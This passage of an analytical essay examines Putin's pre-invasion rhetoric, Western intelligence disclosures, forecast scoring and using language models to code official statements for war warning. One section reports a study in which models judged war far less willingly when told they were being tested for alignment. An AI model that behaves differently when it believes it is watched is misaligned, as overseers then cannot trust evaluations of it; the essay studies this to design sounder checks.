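| 9 December 2021 | Events in Donbas look like genocide | Protection of kin |
| 17 December 2021 | NATO must admit no new members and keep its forces out of Eastern Europe | Security demand, probably counterfeit diplomacy |
| 17–21 February 2022 | Ukraine is attacking Donbas and sending saboteurs | Claimed emergency, at least partly staged |
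| 24 February 2022 | Russia must stop a genocide and defend itself | Protection of kin and self-defence |

The accusation of genocide is the easiest to check. The UN's human rights office counted more than 2,000 civilian deaths in the Donbas war in 2014 and 25 in 2021. Putin's language became harsher after these deaths had fallen by about 99 percent, which is hard to explain if they were his reason for acting. He had already accused Chechens of genocide against Russians early in his presidency, to justify a war in Chechnya.

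In the LMU interview *Putin's war rhetoric* (2025), the literary scholar Riccardo Nicolosi identifies a geopolitical argument alongside the humanitarian, defensive and historical ones: Putin presents the war as resistance to a Western-dominated world order. Nicolosi thinks Putin combined these arguments to reach Russians, Russian speakers elsewhere and foreign governments at once. He considers all four arguments spurious and believes Putin really wanted to punish Ukraine for 2014, silence opposition at home and show his power abroad. Nicolosi may be right about these motives, but the speeches alone can't confirm them.

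### What the text studies can date

*Putin's Paranoia*, by the Ukrainian data journalists at TEXTY, studies 10,000 transcripts from 22 years of Putin's rule. It finds that he turned against the West in 2006 and 2007 and against Ukraine in 2013 and 2014, paid Ukraine less attention early in the pandemic, and became hostile again in 2021. Only the last shift came within a year or so of the full invasion. TEXTY's main example of it is the July essay, which any analyst could have read at the time.

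Pořízka and Ivankova (2025), in *Quantitative Corpus Analysis of Vladimir Putin's Speeches*, analysed about 1.75 million words of Putin's speeches from the Kremlin's website, covering 1999 to 2024. They compared how often he used the 100 most common words in each period, then used a program to group periods with similar frequencies. With each of three ways of measuring similarity, the program split the speeches at 2012, when Putin returned to the presidency.

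The most common words are mostly ones like "and" and "in", so the split shows a change of style, which new speechwriters or different kinds of event could have caused. The program also grouped the speeches of 1999 and 2000 with the later ones, so growing hostility alone doesn't explain the split. Nicolosi also sees a break in 2012, because Putin answered mass protests that year with repression and more warlike language. That makes the date more credible, but it was two years before the annexation of Crimea and ten before the full invasion.

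Pořízka and Ivankova also scored keywords by a standard formula:

score = f × log(N / n)

Here f is how often the word appears in a text, N is the number of texts used for comparison, and n is the number of those that contain the word. A word scores high if it is common in one text and rare in the others. The average score of Putin's keywords was lowest in 2013, the year before he annexed Crimea, and jumped in 2014, so an analyst relying on it in 2013 would have underestimated the risk.

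The score rose slightly from 2020, but Pořízka and Ivankova pooled the speeches of 2020 to 2022, combining those from before and after the invasion. They also suggest that the pandemic may explain the rise. The score measures how distinctive Putin's vocabulary was, whatever the subject, and it also peaked in 2008, perhaps because of the financial crisis.

Linguists have looked for less deliberate signs in Putin's grammar. Russian nouns change form according to their role in the sentence, and a speaker has to choose one of six cases every time. The linguists took 29 of Putin's texts from 10 February to 2 March 2022 and compared each case's share of his uses of "Ukraine" with its share in a large collection of ordinary Russian:

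difference = 100 × (p − q) / (p + q)

where p is the share in Putin's texts and q the share in ordinary Russian. For the nominative, the case of the subject who acts, "Ukraine" scored about −20, which means that Putin used it in that role about a third less often than usual. For the dative, the case of someone who receives or experiences something, it scored about −30, or 46 percent less often. "Russia" scored about +6 in the dative. The linguists conclude that Putin described Russia as an actor and Ukraine mainly as a place.

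This finding is about how he saw the war, and it has little value as a warning. The comparison texts were novels, film subtitles, journalism and the Bible, not Putin's earlier speeches, so they can't show whether his grammar had changed. His army was also nearly in place by 10 February. The drop in his use of "I" that psychologists reported that month came just as late.

### What outsiders could see beforehand

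Russia first massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then announced on 22 April that its exercises were over. It began a second build-up in September. By 18 February 2022, the United States estimated the force at up to 190,000 troops. The Intercept (2022) reported that American intelligence agencies found the build-up much easier to monitor than Putin's intentions were to determine, and that Russia did little to hide it.

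Russia began accusing Ukraine of fascism more than five years before it seized Crimea and more than thirteen before the full invasion. The accusations could therefore help identify Ukraine as a country at risk, but not when an attack was likely. Researchers writing in The Conversation argue that, with hindsight, these statements should have caused alarm, noting that Russia said similar things about Georgia before invading it in 2008. But Russia also complained about Estonia and Latvia for decades without invading either, and its language towards Ukraine softened in the years just before it took Crimea.

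Putin's July essay was a more useful warning because it came two months before the second build-up and seven months before the invasion. Readers could not have known that at the time, since he had just met President Biden in Geneva and hardly mentioned Ukraine. The essay became much more worrying once the troops returned in September.

Much of the information that now seems decisive came out later. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), an investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that the CIA never established when Putin decided to invade, though some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020 as most likely. If they are right, Putin had already made the decision that the essay defended.

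The investigation also found that Putin kept his plans from Lavrov, from his own spokesman and from the official who managed his Ukraine policy. Their denials may have been sincere, but they were worthless as evidence of his plans. Giving a foreign minister's words extra weight because of his rank makes sense only if he knows what his president intends.

The order of events is the best evidence that the incidents of February 2022 were pretexts. Russia had spent five months assembling an invasion force before the separatists stepped up their shelling on 17 February. On 18 February the separatist leaders released videos announcing an evacuation of civilians because Ukraine was about to attack. Metadata showed that the leaders had recorded the videos on 16 February, the day before the shelling increased.

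### Why so many analysts expected a bluff

In an anonymous survey of political analysts less than a year before the invasion, only one respondent predicted it. Davlikanova and Kompantseva (2022), in *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball*, cite the survey and list nine think-tank and expert assessments from 2021. By their reading, an invasion was rated as likely in one assessment, relatively likely in another, and anywhere from possible in the longer term to highly unlikely in the rest.

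The list is a little unfair to the doubters because it mixes forecasts made at different times. An analyst who said in April 2021 that Russia would not attack soon was right, since it did not attack for another ten months. The later errors are more instructive. In November two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment described a drive to the Dnieper River and a puppet government in Kyiv, which was close to the actual plan, but they doubted that the Kremlin wanted a long occupation of so much land. On 21 December Keir Giles of Chatham House wrote that Russia had cheaper and more manageable ways to hurt Ukraine than sending tanks across the border.

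European governments reasoned similarly. France's ambassador in Kyiv said that his country had the same information about the troops as the Americans but drew different conclusions about Putin's intentions. A Western intelligence service obtained Russian estimates that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight. Even that was about 4 million people, far too many for the force at the border to control. Polish intelligence saw that many of the troops in Belarus were new recruits short of fuel and ammunition, and took them for a diversion.

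Those who doubted that Putin would invade were right that the plan was bad, but they wrongly concluded that he would not try it, when he could believe that Ukraine would collapse. A British defence intelligence official said the French and Germans had begun by asking why Putin would invade, while the British asked why he wouldn't.

The Iraq War had also damaged American credibility. One European foreign minister who had believed the Americans in 2003 reminded the US secretary of state of that. Allies often received the most sensitive intelligence without being told its source, so they had to take it on trust.

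President Zelensky had another reason to play down the warnings. He feared that panic would wreck Ukraine's economy and bring down the state without an invasion, and he suspected that this was Putin's real plan. In January he told Ukrainians to stay calm and not to stock up on food.

Davlikanova and Kompantseva argue that signs of the invasion were visible in the American and British media. They found 662 American and 164 British publications in 2021 on war between Russia and Ukraine, and identified three periods of heavy coverage, in April, in mid-June and from late November. Russia did not invade within eight months of the first two. The third began after American officials had warned their allies of an invasion, so by then the media were partly repeating American intelligence. A forecaster who used both the number of articles and the official warnings would have counted some of the same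 evidence twice.

### Announcing the pretexts in advance

In the autumn of 2021 Biden told his officials to share more intelligence with allies and to publish some of it. Officials from different agencies checked each release for anything that might reveal a source. On 3 December the United States published satellite photographs of the build-up and said that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops. On 14 January it accused Russia of sending saboteurs into eastern Ukraine to stage an incident. On 22 January Britain said that Russia wanted to install a little-known former member of parliament as Ukraine's leader, a claim that many people found absurd.

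In early February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack on Russian territory or Russian speakers, using corpses and actors playing mourners. They released no footage, documents or intercepts. When a reporter pressed the State Department's spokesman for evidence, he pointed to the announcement itself. Russia denied having such a plan.

No film on that scale is known to have appeared. But separatists showed journalists bodies at the scene of a supposed Ukrainian bombing on 22 February, and investigators who studied the pictures found that one skull had the kind of cut made in an autopsy. This smaller fake makes the American claim more believable, but it does not prove that anyone had planned the larger one.

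Gurantz explains why describing a staged incident before it happens can help. An accusation made afterwards looks like an excuse, but if an incident matches a detailed description given a week earlier, somebody must have planned it. The description has to be specific, because a general warning that Russia would stage "provocations" was bound to look right in Donbas, where the two sides had been shelling each other for years.

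The disclosures resembled threat inflation, because a government was citing secret evidence of an enemy plot and asking the public to believe it, as Roosevelt had done with the forged map. Russia called the warnings provocative. The American case was easier to trust because commercial satellite pictures confirmed that the troops were there, though they did not confirm the plots. It also helped that on 8 December Biden had ruled out sending American soldiers to Ukraine, so he was not making a case for an attack of his own.

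### Restraint and negotiation

Gurantz calls denying an opponent a pretext "counterjustification", and he includes military restraint and diplomacy in it along with the disclosures. The United States sent only 3,000 extra troops to Eastern Europe before the invasion and approved $200 million in additional military aid for Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers had orders not to return fire unless they absolutely had to. American officials worried that detailed intelligence might tempt Ukraine to strike first.

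The United States took the same approach to the draft treaties. It refused to give Russia a veto over who joined NATO, but offered talks on missiles, arms control and military exercises, and put this in writing on 26 January. Russia could still call the reply inadequate, but it could not claim that its proposals had gone unanswered. Gurantz suspects that Russia designed the treaties to be rejected, though he leaves it to historians whether some acceptable deal could have prevented the war.

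The United States had other reasons for restraint. Biden feared a direct war between nuclear powers. The Pentagon expected Ukraine to lose quickly, and in November 2021 it refused a Ukrainian request for more and better weapons. Ukraine's defence minister compared this to pitying a neighbour with three days to live but not buying him expensive medicine.

### Did exposure help?

Western governments supported Ukraine far more strongly than Russia seems to have expected. By late 2024, the United States had provided about $75 billion in military assistance, European countries together had given more aid overall, and Finland and Sweden had joined NATO. Gurantz's best evidence that counterjustification contributed to this support is that even critics of it such as Mearsheimer and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who blame Western policy for the conflict, accept that Putin started the war.

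Western audiences might have blamed Russia even without the disclosures. An army of 190,000 crossing a border from several directions leaves little doubt about who attacked, and Gurantz concedes that the invasion alone could have produced the reaction. Many governments outside the West kept normal relations with Russia, although audiences there could hear the same disclosures. A fair test of the disclosures' effect would need a similar invasion that nobody had exposed. The seizure of Crimea is a poor comparison because it killed very few people and was over within weeks.

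The disclosures also failed to persuade many allies that the attack was coming. American officials told reporters that a secret briefing at NATO on 17 November was a turning point in allied attitudes, but the Taipei Times account describes mainly scepticism at the briefing. France and Germany still rejected the idea of a full invasion on the evening before it began. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service flew into Kyiv that night, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out. Poland changed its mind in the final two weeks, partly because of its own new intelligence about the troops in Belarus.

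Intelligence mattered more to governments that already believed it. Admiral Tony Radakin, who then headed Britain's armed forces, credits "extraordinary intelligence" with helping Britain commit early to Ukraine (interview in Freedman and Freedman, 2026, *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami*). His account supports the value of good warning, but Britain had seen most of the secret evidence and did not need the public version.

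### The price of denying a pretext

The policy, which one former American official called "deterrence by disclosure", did not stop the invasion. The hope was that Putin would hold back if he lost his excuses, but he went ahead with very thin ones. The Cipher Brief's *How America Appeased Putin* (2026) argues that weak American responses to Putin's earlier tests had convinced the Kremlin that the United States would not stand in the way.

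If so, the restraint that made Russia look like the aggressor may also have made an invasion look less risky. But if Putin had decided to invade in 2020, a few more weapons shipments in late 2021 probably would not have changed his mind. Nobody knows which is true, and a government in the next crisis will face the same uncertainty when it decides whether to show restraint.

Negotiating with a government that intends to attack risks appeasement. On 19 January 2022, Biden suggested that NATO might be divided over how to respond to a "minor incursion", and critics thought the remark invited a limited attack. Gurantz interprets the episode more favourably, arguing that Putin's refusal of this smaller option showed the extent of his aims. Both interpretations are compatible with what happened.

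Officials left out details to protect their sources, which made the warnings less convincing to allies. A government can't fully avoid this trade-off, because the details that would persuade a sceptic are often the ones that would reveal the source to an enemy. It is not publicly known whether Russia found and cut off any American sources as a result of the warnings.

The harm to Ukraine was more immediate, because public talk of war frightened investors and residents. Ukraine's army commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, has said that his country should have declared martial law by February at the latest and that it suffered badly for being unprepared. A Ukrainian military intelligence general disagrees and believes that if Zelensky had told people to prepare, millions would have fled and the country would most likely have fallen.

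The tactic may also become less effective with use. Gurantz expects future aggressors to guard their plots better, seize on accidental clashes that nobody could have predicted, or publish fabricated intelligence. Western services still use the tactic. Schmitz (2026), in *CIA‑Chef nennt Moskaus Zeitplan*, reported that the heads of the CIA and MI6 spoke publicly about Putin's plans in December 2026. The Irish Times' *Public interventions by spy chiefs can be problematic for democracy* (2026) objected to governments using intelligence services for public diplomacy. Each announcement relies on the credibility that the services regained in 2022, and they could lose much of it if one proves wrong.

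### Scoring a warning that changes events

In April 2021, American intelligence suggested that Putin might use his annual speech on the 21st to make the case for military action in Ukraine. Biden called Putin a week before the speech, asked him to pull back and proposed a summit. The speech was much milder on Ukraine than the Americans had feared, and Russia ended its exercises the next day.

A scorekeeper would have to record this as a false alarm, even though the intelligence may have been correct and Biden's call may have changed Putin's plans. Putin may also have wanted a summit all along, or decided to wait for a better moment. The absence of the alleged video is just as hard to interpret, because Russia may have dropped the plot after it was exposed, or there may never have been a plot. If forecasters count every predicted event that doesn't happen as a success for the warning, no outcome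 can prove them wrong.

Ignoring the effect of warnings is just as bad. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of attack in each of ten crises, and eight attacks would follow if the forecasts stayed secret. The Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.16. If publishing the warnings prevents four of those attacks, the score rises to 0.40. Someone who said 50 percent every time would then score 0.25, better than the well-calibrated forecaster whose warnings prevented four attacks.

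One remedy is to state in advance both the probability of an attack if the government keeps the warning secret and the probability if it publishes the warning and acts on it. Only one can be tested in each crisis, but over many crises the two sets of forecasts could be scored separately. The comparison would still be imperfect, because governments choose when to publish and probably do so in the most dangerous cases.

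Forecasters can also predict intermediate steps that a warning is less likely to alter. In December, for example, the United States predicted that Russia would assemble up to 175,000 troops, which anyone with satellite pictures could check. The date of an invasion is harder to predict. On 11 February American officials said that the invasion might begin on the 16th, but it began on the 24th. A forecast that it would begin within two weeks would have been right. Publishing the date may have delayed the invasion.

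The main forecast, that Russia would invade, is easy to score because Russia did so despite the warnings. The accompanying forecast, that Kyiv would fall within weeks, was wrong, mostly because forecasters overrated Russia's army and underrated Ukraine's. A warning to Ukraine may also have contributed a little. On 18 February a Western official spent three hours explaining to Ukraine's military intelligence chief how Russia planned to seize Hostomel airfield outside Kyiv, which helped Ukraine prepare some last-minute defences there.

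## Language models as readers of official rhetoric

Putin's speeches are on the Kremlin's website, but few analysts had time to read all of them closely before the invasion of Ukraine. Researchers who covered thousands of his speeches counted common words or keywords instead. Counting the word "genocide" doesn't distinguish an accusation against a neighbour from a speech at a memorial. A language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions about new text, can usually tell the two apart and can process thousands of speeches in a day.

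Language models are therefore well suited to finding justification rhetoric, but there is very little evidence on whether their findings would improve a forecast of an attack.

### A scheme for coding statements

A forecaster could use a language model as follows:

1. Collect every public statement on foreign policy by officials who can speak for the government, in the original language and with the time of publication. Include quiet years and governments that never attacked anyone.
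2. Ask the model the same questions about each statement. Give it a short list of allowed answers, including "not stated", and make it quote the words that support its choice.
3. Have two people who know the language answer the same questions for a sample of statements, without seeing the model's answers.
4. Count the answers for each pair of states in each month.
5. Add the counts to a forecasting model that already includes geography, rivalry and past disputes, and check whether its forecasts for later months improve.

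The questions should be based on what earlier research suggests is informative. Hunt's results on Iran are a reason to ask separately whether a speaker describes a danger and whether the speaker calls for action on it. Those of Mitchell, Hensel and colleagues are a reason to record what the speaker demands for ethnic kin.

None of the questions should be about whether the speaker is sincere or whether war is coming. The text doesn't contain either answer, so the model would have to guess from whatever it has learned about the country.

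### One statement, worked through

Suppose a foreign minister says this about a neighbouring state:

> The people of the coast have belonged to our nation for two hundred years. Now their lives are in danger. We have asked the government across the border eleven times to protect them. If it has not done so by 1 June, we cannot stand idly by.

| Question | Answer | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
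| Does the neighbour threaten the speaker's own state? | Not stated | None |
| Does the speaker claim a historical right to land? | Unclear | "belonged to our nation for two hundred years" |
| Are ethnic kin in danger? | Yes | "their lives are in danger" |
| What does the speaker demand for them? | Better treatment | "to protect them" |
| Have peaceful means failed? | Yes, by implication | "asked … eleven times" |
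| Is there a deadline? | Yes | "by 1 June" |
| Does the speaker threaten or call for force? | Yes, without naming an action | "cannot stand idly by" |

The statement is an identity claim, because the minister demands that the neighbouring government act. It isn't irredentist, because he doesn't ask for union. It also counts as justification rhetoric, because he presents force as necessary in the last sentence.

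The instructions need a rule for the unclear answer. The minister says that the people belong to his nation, which is not quite a claim to the land they live on. The rule might count only claims to the territory itself, which would make the answer "not stated". Two careful readers could still disagree, and if this happens often, the forecaster should rewrite or drop the question.

A month later the minister might say that the coast must decide its own future. The recorded demand would then change from better treatment to independence. Counting hostile words would probably not reveal this change, because the new statement is milder in tone.

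The scheme's results can also depend on whether a statement is read in its original language. If the ministry's English version ended with "we remain deeply concerned", the answer about force would change to "not stated", and the statement would no longer be counted as justification rhetoric.

### From answers to monthly counts

Even a fairly accurate model can distort the counts, because most official statements don't make a case for force. Suppose 2 percent of a government's statements make one in an ordinary month, and a model finds 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 statements, it would flag 18 of the 20 that do and 49 of the 980 that don't. The flagged share would be 6.7 percent, more than three times the true share, and almost three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

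If the true share then rose to 15 percent, the flagged share would rise to about 17.8 percent. The real increase is more than sevenfold, but in the flags it looks less than threefold. A forecaster who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the ordinary month, that gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2 percent.

Human readers have to measure the model's error rates, which are hard to estimate when justification rhetoric is rare. A random sample of 500 statements would contain only about ten cases. If the model found nine of the ten, its true recall could still be anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. The readers therefore need to check many of the flagged statements as well as a large random sample of the unflagged ones.

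One person's labels aren't enough to validate a classifier. For *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, a single researcher labelled 2,000 Ukrainian posts from before and after the 2022 invasion, used 1,600 to train classifiers for solidarity and hostility, and tested them on the other 400. The classifiers agreed with the researcher about 87 percent of the time, which is respectable but doesn't show whether a second person would have labelled the posts the same way.

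### The nearest tests so far

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus*, came closest to this scheme. From the 1,138 speeches that governments gave in the UN General Assembly's annual debates from 2002 to 2007, they used a topic model to select the 200 most concerned with Iraq. One language model then wrote 47 multiple-choice questions about the Iraq War, and another answered them for each selected speech. The researchers then used a statistical model to look for sets of answers that tended to occur together.

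It found three groups of speeches. The first did not discuss the war. The second questioned the war's justification, especially the claims about weapons of mass destruction, and called the war illegal or illegitimate without UN authorisation. The third defended the war as a way to enforce Security Council resolutions and fight terrorism.

Bai and colleagues checked the groups against membership of the "Coalition of the Willing", the governments that publicly backed the United States. Members gave most of the speeches defending the war, and other countries gave the vast majority of those against it. The few critical speeches by members came after 2004, when it was widely known that Iraq had not had the weapons.

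The case for war was most prominent in the speeches of September 2002, six months before the invasion. That would have been a useful lead time, but Bai and colleagues did their analysis in hindsight. They told the system to look for the Iraq War, and the language model that wrote the questions had been trained on text about that war. An analyst in 2002 could have guessed that Iraq was the right subject, since Bush used his speech that month to argue for war. Choosing the right subject and questions would be much harder for a dispute that few people were watching.

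The check also concerns which side a government took, not whether it would attack. In 2003 and 2004, Iceland, which has no army, was among the ten countries whose speeches most resembled the American one.

Bai and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Chinese versions of the speeches and found a similar split between members and other countries. But only 117 of the 200 speeches that the topic model selected in Chinese were also in the English set. A warning system could therefore analyze different texts depending on the language, even if it reached the same answers.

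They also tried to save money by having the language model answer questions about only 100 speeches and predicting its answers for the rest. If their error measure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the predictions gave the model's actual answer a typical probability of about 43 percent. That accuracy may be enough to sort speeches into broad groups, but a forecaster looking for one new sentence about a deadline shouldn't rely on predictions from similar speeches.

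Models have had more trouble with news about the war in Ukraine. Tyagi, Bouri and Gupta (2025), in *Improving Narrative Classification and Explanation via Fine Tuned Language Models*, tried to label articles with storylines from a fixed list, including storylines that were only implied. BERT proposed labels, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, removed those that seemed wrong. The F1 score was 0.33 for the main storylines about the war and 0.20 for the more detailed ones. A classifier would score 0.33 if, for example, two-thirds of its labels were wrong and it missed two-thirds of the correct ones.

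The same system scored 0.60 on the main storylines about climate change, so the war seems to have been a harder subject. Current models would probably do much better than GPT-4o. The coding scheme is also easier in some ways, because it mostly covers explicit claims. But a phrase such as "cannot stand idly by" only implies force, and such phrases are the most important ones for a warning system to label correctly.

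*Predicting organized collective violence through hostile discourse in social media* (2025) comes closer to forecasting. It trained a classifier on social media posts in many languages to distinguish those written before organised violence from those written after it. A 2022 thesis with a similar design, *Predicting Collective Violence from Coordinated Hostile Information Campaigns in Social Media*, explains that a post's label depends on whether nearby violent events came after or before it.

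A model has to distinguish the days before violence from the days after it begins, because journalists and officials write about violence most once it has started. A model that only reacts to angry or frightened language will often give its warning too late. *Predicting organized collective violence through hostile discourse in social media* reports that a multilingual classifier made more accurate predictions than traditional machine learning. But an analyst also has to distinguish the days before violence from the far more numerous days when none is coming. The posts in the study came from ordinary users rather than governments, and much organised violence takes place within one country, so the result may not apply to official rhetoric before interstate wars.

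### New collections of official speeches

Data for a better test now exist for Russia. *Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (Blinova, Emuru et al., 2026) compiles 19,396 speeches in Russian and 15,610 in English from the websites of the Kremlin and the Russian foreign ministry. The Kremlin speeches run from 31 December 1999 to September 2025 and the ministry's from March 2004 to October 2025. Together they cover the months before Russia's attacks on Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, as well as many months when Russia started no new war.

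A forecaster who read only English would miss almost a quarter of the Kremlin's Russian transcripts, because 3,246 of the 13,340 have no English version. The Kremlin translated some of the longest meetings and press conferences only in part or not at all. Even where both versions exist, Blinova and colleagues warn that they are not always identical. The differences could be informative, since a threat that appears only in Russian, for example, is probably meant for Russians.

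Blinova and colleagues suggest using the data for early warning but make no forecasts. A forecaster using the data would have thousands of speeches but only about three Russian attacks on neighbours to learn from. A useful model would need similar collections of speeches from many other governments, including those that made threats but stayed at peace.

The Geopolitical Speech Lab, an online database, holds 993 Chinese foreign ministry speeches from 2005 to 2025 and 3,204 speeches, interviews and appearances by Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, since late 2013. Its tools count 67 keywords. About 30 percent of Lavrov's texts in 2024, for instance, mentioned BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China.

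There are fewer than four Chinese speeches a month, so one threatening speech could raise the monthly share by 25 percentage points. A forecaster would have to add other sources, such as the *People's Daily*, or count over longer periods and lose some warning time. There are plenty of texts by Lavrov, but Putin reportedly kept the plan to invade Ukraine from him, so even a perfect reading of them might not have revealed it.

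### Answers that change with the language

A model's answers should depend on what a minister said rather than the language he used. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives reason for concern that language affects them too. In September 2026, Chupilkin asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 answers.

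Half of the statements took Russia's side, such as the claim that its intervention was necessary to protect Russian speakers. The other half took Ukraine's. Chupilkin calculated

balance = average agreement with Russia's side − average agreement with Ukraine's side

on a scale from −100 to 100. The answers favoured Ukraine in every language, but by 70.5 points in Ukrainian and only 45.0 in Russian. The lead was 53.9 points in Swedish, 42.7 in Mandarin and 27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

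Poor translation may explain some of the spread. Software produced and checked the translations, and a model that processes a statement in Sango poorly may give a middling answer to both sides, which moves the balance towards zero. This explains the gap between Russian and Ukrainian less convincingly, since models learn from far more text in Russian. Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime narratives have entered the training text, whether or not anyone planted them, but does not trace any particular one.

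Most of these statements are about who is right, which can't be determined from a speech. The coding scheme records what a speaker said, so the language should matter less. Bai and colleagues got similar results from English and Chinese speeches, which is mildly reassuring. But they compared broad groups of speeches, so they would not have detected a small difference in how a model handles veiled threats.

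Such a difference could mislead a forecaster. If two governments each make 100 threats, and the model detects 90 in one language and 70 in the other, the first government will look almost 30 percent more threatening. Comparing each government only with its own past removes most of this problem, as long as the error rates stay the same. To measure the difference, a forecaster could code the 10,094 Kremlin speeches that exist in both Russian and English, then have people examine the pairs where the answers differ to see whether the Kremlin changed the text or the model coded it differently.

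### Judgments that change under test

People usually check a model on a small sample before they trust it with the rest, which only works if the model answers the same way in both settings. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) showed that it may not. Twenty models played a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Each scenario set five factors to low or high: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to start the war ten times for each of the 32 combinations.

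Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, with declines for all twenty models. One of Google's models dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

The extra sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because success and public support had less effect than before, while the effect of civilian deaths showed no clear general increase.

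The models in this experiment were making decisions, so the results don't show that a model would misreport what a minister said. Whether a speech contains a deadline leaves much less room for judgment than whether to start a war. The risk is probably greatest for borderline questions, such as whether a vague warning amounts to a threat of force. A forecaster can reduce it by using identical instructions for the check and the real work, and by mixing the sample with ordinary statements. Saying in the instructions that people will grade the answers for safety or fairness would be a mistake.

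### Forecasting a war as it unfolded

A forecaster could also skip the coding and ask a model directly for the chance of war. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, did this for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They chose 11 points between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers people could later check. At each point, five models received news articles from up to twelve outlets, newest first, and gave a probability for each question.

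On the eve of the war, the models estimated a 75 to 90 percent chance of direct American strikes on Iran. They relied mainly on the size of the American build-up, which one response described as a trap of Trump's own making. This fits the American cases of 2025 and 2026, in which military movements were a better guide than speeches. However, the articles given to the models included a published estimate of a 90 percent chance of military action, which the models may partly have repeated.

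The models did less well on the next question, which asked whether the United States could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Three of the five gave that a chance of 60 or 65 percent, although they had just put the chance of strikes at 75 or 80 percent. The two outcomes can overlap a little, but not enough to reconcile these numbers easily. Two of the three gave a lot of weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks.

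Li and colleagues scored the answers as

score = 1 − average of |p − y|

where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event had happened by the time they wrote and 0 if it hadn't. The average score was 0.72. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would get 0.50, so the models did better than that. They scored 0.79 on economic questions, such as gas prices, and 0.67 on questions about leaders' signals and about the war spreading to other countries. The lower figures are for the questions closest to reading a government's intentions.

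Unlike the Brier score, this score rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.58, while one who says 100 percent can expect 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that very assertive answers can inflate the results, and present the numbers only as support for their reading of the models' reasoning.

All the questions concern one war that did happen, so the study can't show how often the same models would predict strikes in a crisis that ends without them. Greenland would have been a good comparison. The study also used models from early 2026 and ran each question only once.

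Comparisons with human forecasters go out of date even faster. Li and colleagues cite ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events on which models in 2024 did substantially worse than expert forecasters. Models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to their current ability. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which models changed their forecasts too little and inconsistently when new information arrived. That weakness would matter in the last weeks before an attack, but newer models may have less of it.

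### Why past wars make poor tests

Language models have usually learned how older wars turned out, as BERT had with America's wars, so Li and colleagues chose a war that began after the models' training had ended. If a researcher shows a current model only news from January 2022 and asks how likely Russia is to invade Ukraine, a high answer may come from what the model learned about the invasion in training rather than from the news.

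A model that has memorized how past crises ended can look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose a model gets a Brier score of 0.20 on new crises, where lower is better. If it has memorized the outcomes of 80 percent of old crises, answers those perfectly, and scores 0.20 on the rest, its score on the old crises would be 0.04.

Splitting the data by date prevents leakage in older classifiers, but it can't remove an outcome that a language model has already learned. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't work reliably either, according to another 2026 study that Li and colleagues cite. Deleting country names helps only a little, because a demand about NATO membership and a build-up of 190,000 troops are enough to identify the crisis.

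A language model's knowledge of past wars can bias its coding of texts as well as its forecasts. A model that has learned of the invasion of Ukraine may be more likely to find a threat of force in Putin's July 2021 essay than in the same words from a government that never attacked anyone. The monthly counts would then be higher before real wars, and a forecasting model that used them would look accurate even though it was never given the outcomes. A forecaster can check for this bias by swapping the country names in a passage and seeing whether the language model's answers change. Human readers have the same weakness, which may have affected how Montgomery's coders read the editorials on Iraq.

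News articles can also reveal the outcome. To prevent this, Li and colleagues gave the models only articles dated before each point in time. But when asked whether Iran would retaliate, based on the material for 28 February, one model put the chance at 95 percent and cited Iranian missile strikes on American bases that had already taken place. It also named a new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March. A news site had probably updated an article without changing its date. Later information may also have helped other answers, including those for the eve of the war.

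The cleanest solution is to make forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and store them where nobody can change them. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a past crisis, but having much less training text might by itself make it perform worse than a current model.

### No published forecast of an attack

A limited search of the research literature found no published system that has used justification rhetoric to forecast attacks between states. One may exist, particularly inside a government that has no reason to publish it. Bai and colleagues had funding from a US federal laboratory, which suggests official interest in measuring narratives. But they studied a war in hindsight, and Li and colleagues gave their models news coverage instead of official statements.

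In a fair trial, researchers would fix the pairs of states, the questions and the definition of an attack in advance. Each month they would publish two probabilities of attack for each pair, one from a model that uses geography, rivalry, past disputes and troop movements, and one from the same model with the rhetoric counts added. A clearly better Brier score for the second set of forecasts would show that the rhetoric adds predictive information.

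The trial would take years because attacks are rare. Suppose ten attacks a year occurred among the watched pairs, and the counts raised recall from 50 to 70 percent without adding false alarms. After three years, the counts would have helped catch only six more of the 30 attacks, and chance could account for part of the difference.

The language model would also have to stay the same throughout, or the counts might change when governments' rhetoric had not. Chupilkin notes that companies can alter their models without notice. A forecaster could avoid that by using a downloadable model and keeping a copy. When a better model came out, the forecaster could use both to code the same statements for a few months, to distinguish changes in rhetoric from differences between the models.

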